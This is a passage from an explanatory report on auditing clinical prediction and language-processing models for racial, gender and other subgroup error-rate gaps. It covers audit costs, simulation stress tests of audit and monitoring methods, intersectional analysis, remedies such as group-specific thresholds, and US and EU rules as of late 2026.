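The audit took an average of 115 person-hours per setting, spread over 8 to 10 months. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours, and presenting the results took one. The team estimated that a repeat would take about 75 hours. The audit needed staff with special access to extract Epic's predictions, and a way to link patients to the clinicians who had recently treated them. It still lost about a quarter of the cancer and hospital medicine labels when matching them to Epic's predictions, and nearly half when matching them to the Stanford model's.

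Ten decision makers, mostly attending physicians, answered a survey after seeing the results. All ten said performance by subgroup would affect their decision to use a model, and nine said the same about calibration by subgroup. Eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits. These answers are encouraging but weak evidence of what a typical hospital would do, because the respondents were the study's coauthors and the survey asked about intentions.

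### Stress tests of an audit

Roy and colleagues tested their KAISEN audit procedure only on simulated patients, with gaps they had built in, because an audit's answer can't be checked in real hospital data, where nobody knows the true gap or its cause. They simulated 16 diseases, with 12,000 patients in each population, and compared groups defined by 15 characteristics such as race, income and insurance. The results concern the audit method, not the size of gaps in real hospitals.

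The size of a gap was a poor guide to whether the audit would find it statistically significant. The correlation between a characteristic's average gap and the number of diseases in which the gap was significant was 0.56. Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable gap raised it to 0.78. The 27-point gap for race was significant in only 11 of the 16 diseases because the smallest racial group had about nine positive cases, while the 19-point gap for food security was significant in all 16.

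The 11-point age gap was never significant, but the minimum detectable gap for age was 33 points. The calculated minimum is only a rough guide, since the 10-point disability gap was significant in all 16 diseases despite a calculated minimum of 17. One reason for the discrepancy is that the formula treats both groups as if they were as small as the smallest group.

Roy and colleagues also tested a diagnostic meant to identify the cause of a gap. It replaces the inputs suspected of being proxies for group membership with another group's values and measures how much the predictions change. It also measures how much the predictions differ from the recorded labels. Based on these two results, the diagnostic attributes the gap to either the model or the labels, or finds no material gap.

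The diagnostic was right in all 144 cases where at most one cause of a gap was present, either the model or the labels, and the researchers gave it the correct inputs. When they gave it unrelated inputs in 48 cases where the model was the cause, it found no material gap in 36 and attributed the gap to the labels in the other 12. Nothing in the output indicated that the test had failed. When both causes were present, it identified only the model in 21 cases and only the labels in the other 27.

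This weakness is probably worse for notes. An auditor can list and justify the columns of a structured dataset in advance, but information about race is spread over many words in a note. An auditor who deletes a short list of suspect words and sees no change in the predictions may have chosen the wrong words.

The last test was of a monitor for use after deployment. It adds up how far the gap in each batch of 1,200 patients exceeds its usual level, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. With the middle of the three limits tested, it detected 40 of 48 artificial deteriorations, after an average of about 3,000 patients. It also raised 27 false alarms, all in one of the three sets of simulated populations, while seven of the eight missed deteriorations were in another. A limit that works at one hospital may therefore work badly at another.

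The delay would also be longer for a rare outcome. Between 17% and 38% of the simulated patients had the disease, but in the opioid example, 1,200 stays would contain only about 15 cases across all groups.

### Combined race and gender groups

Separate audits by race and gender can miss a problem that affects, for example, Black women. In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) looked for such problems in two models rebuilt with data from All of Us, a large US research programme. Neither model used clinical notes. One predicted bleeding in patients taking certain antidepressants, and the other stroke within two years in patients with an irregular heartbeat.

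| Stroke model | By race | By gender | By race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR gap | 1.8 points | 3.2 points | 9.4 points |
| FPR gap | 10.1 points | 1.3 points | 10.3 points |

The largest gap among groups defined by both race and gender can never be smaller than the gap by race or by gender alone. For example, the false negative rate for Black patients is a weighted average of the rates for Black men and Black women, so it must lie between them. Souligne and Subbian conclude that separate audits by race and gender can underestimate disparities. When an audit combines the two, it is useful to test whether the extra gap is larger than chance would produce.

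The stroke model's gap in false negative rates may be due to chance. The test set had 353 strokes. If these were spread over the four groups in proportion to their size and the model missed 40% in every group, the highest and lowest observed false negative rates would still differ by roughly 11 percentage points on average. Souligne and Subbian report that the groups' confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and that most of the disparities were similar to those expected if group membership were random. Some groups had even less data on bleeding. For example, the 183 Asian participants would have had about ten bleeding events at the average rate.

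The Stanford audit has the same difficulty. Lu and colleagues call combined groups crucial because, among positive Hispanic patients on the cancer ward, the Epic model flagged none of the 13 men and 2 of the 9 women. But if the two flagged patients had been picked at random from the 22, both would have been women about 16% of the time. An auditor should still report combined groups, since leaving them out would hide a severe failure. The auditor should choose the most important ones in advance and show the counts.

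### The state of practice

For *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (2024), Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues searched nine databases and search engines in October 2023 and found 355 papers. Only 24 applied language processing to a clinical task with patient data and assessed its fairness. All 24 used data from US hospitals. Most did not justify their methods or report how the group labels were obtained.

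The review gives an example of what an unexamined method can do, a study that removed the most gendered words from notes to reduce bias. This deleted "he" and "she", but also "prostate", "hysterectomy" and "osteoporosis", which a clinical model may need. The review predates most of the work on large language models, so its count of studies is out of date. Its warning about US data still applies to most of the evidence on ethnic gaps.

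In their 2026 framework for substance use, Zhu and colleagues also report that tests of performance among Black and American Indian or Alaska Native patients are uncommon. They recommend checking for bias, designing tools with fairness in mind and involving the affected communities. People who use drugs could help particularly with step 7, because they may recognize slang such as "tranq" (the sedative xylazine) that a clinician or a model misses. The framework is an opinion article and doesn't set a tolerable gap or a minimum number of cases, so a hospital would have to set both itself.

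### Responses to a confirmed gap

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | One group's notes lack relevant facts | Slow, and the changed model needs a new audit |
| Recalibration within groups | Scores are too high or too low for one group | Needs recorded ethnicity and may not narrow the gap |
| Group-specific thresholds | The hospital gives priority to equal error rates | Treats patients with the same score differently |
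| Restricted use | The model is safe for some purposes only | Some patients lose its benefits |
| Withdrawal | The harm outweighs the benefit and nobody can correct it | Everyone loses the cases it finds |

In the opioid example, the hospital could address the main cause by having nurses ask every patient about drug use on admission and write down the answer, so that fewer notes lack the information. Meanwhile, it could use the classifier only in addition to the questionnaire, so that a low score is never a reason to skip it. Withdrawing the classifier would remove the gap in its errors, but the hospital would miss the 216 cases it catches among Black patients and the 332 among White patients, except those that staff find anyway.

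Lowering the threshold for Black patients from 10% to 6% would work faster. The classifier would find 33 more of their cases, and their FNR would fall to 17%, the same as for White patients. But it would also cause 267 more unnecessary visits and raise their FPR from 2.0% to 3.8%, breaking the hospital's 1-point limit. That is about eight unnecessary visits per additional case found, which the hospital would accept because it considers a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit. If the true risk among patients scored between 6% and 10% were 8%, as it is for White patients, there would be more than eleven unnecessary visits per case. Most of the patients whose notes never mention drugs would probably still go unflagged.

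The hospital could also lower the threshold to 6% for everyone. The false negative rate would fall to 17% for Black patients and 9% for White patients, narrowing the gap from 11 to 8 points without using anyone's ethnicity. Across these two groups, the change would find 65 more cases and add 635 unnecessary visits, or about ten for each additional case.

In the KAISEN simulations, group-specific thresholds narrowed the largest error-rate gap between insurance groups in all 48 runs, from 51 to 22 points on average. Recalibrating the scores within each group improved calibration in 33 runs but narrowed the gap in only 19 and widened it in 28, so a hospital that recalibrates has to measure the error rates again. How the thresholds are chosen also matters. Souligne and Subbian's stroke model used a separate threshold for each subgroup, chosen to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity,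 and still had an FPR gap of 10 points by race.

The main ethical objection to group-specific thresholds is that two patients with identical notes and scores may receive different care because of their recorded ethnicity. The objection is much stronger when the scores are accurate than when they are miscalibrated, because a single threshold applied to miscalibrated scores already treats equally ill patients differently. Recalibration within groups raises the same objection, because it changes a patient's score according to ethnicity.

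Group-specific thresholds also face practical objections. A patient with the wrong ethnicity on record gets the wrong threshold, and the hospital needs some rule for patients with none recorded. A threshold for Hispanic patients in the opioid example would be based on 40 cases or fewer. Zhu and colleagues recommend group-specific thresholds as one possible remedy but warn that hospitals often fail to record race and ethnicity reliably. Roy and colleagues, whose simulations favour the method, would still require explicit legal, ethical and clinical oversight.

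### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", according to a law firm summary, McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term covers paper flowcharts as well as software. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* reports that hospitals using such tools must also take steps to identify and reduce discrimination. The rule sets no numerical limit on error-rate gaps.

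A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The other provisions remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), and they include the section on decision support tools.

The ban creates legal risk whether or not a hospital sets thresholds by race. Setting them by race uses race explicitly, so the hospital may have to defend the practice even if the aim is to miss fewer Black patients. It may also have to defend doing nothing if it knows that its single threshold misses more Black patients.

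A proposal would repeal the federal requirement for "model cards" on predictive tools in certified health record software. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 facts about each tool, such as its intended use, known risks, training data and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the cards must also cover any use of demographic data. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal.

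The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalized the repeal on October 26, 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the new rule eliminates the model cards. ONC presents the change as a way to cut developers' costs and support innovation. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, with some parts following on January 1, 2027. The old requirement therefore still formally applied in early December 2026.

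After the repeal, hospitals will still have their duty under Section 1557, but federal rules will no longer guarantee them the information that would help them meet it. A hospital that wants to know which patients a vendor trained and tested its classifier on will have to require the vendor to disclose this in the contract, or rely on its own audit.

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment that changed these dates has been in force since July 27, 2026 (The National Law Review, July 2026).
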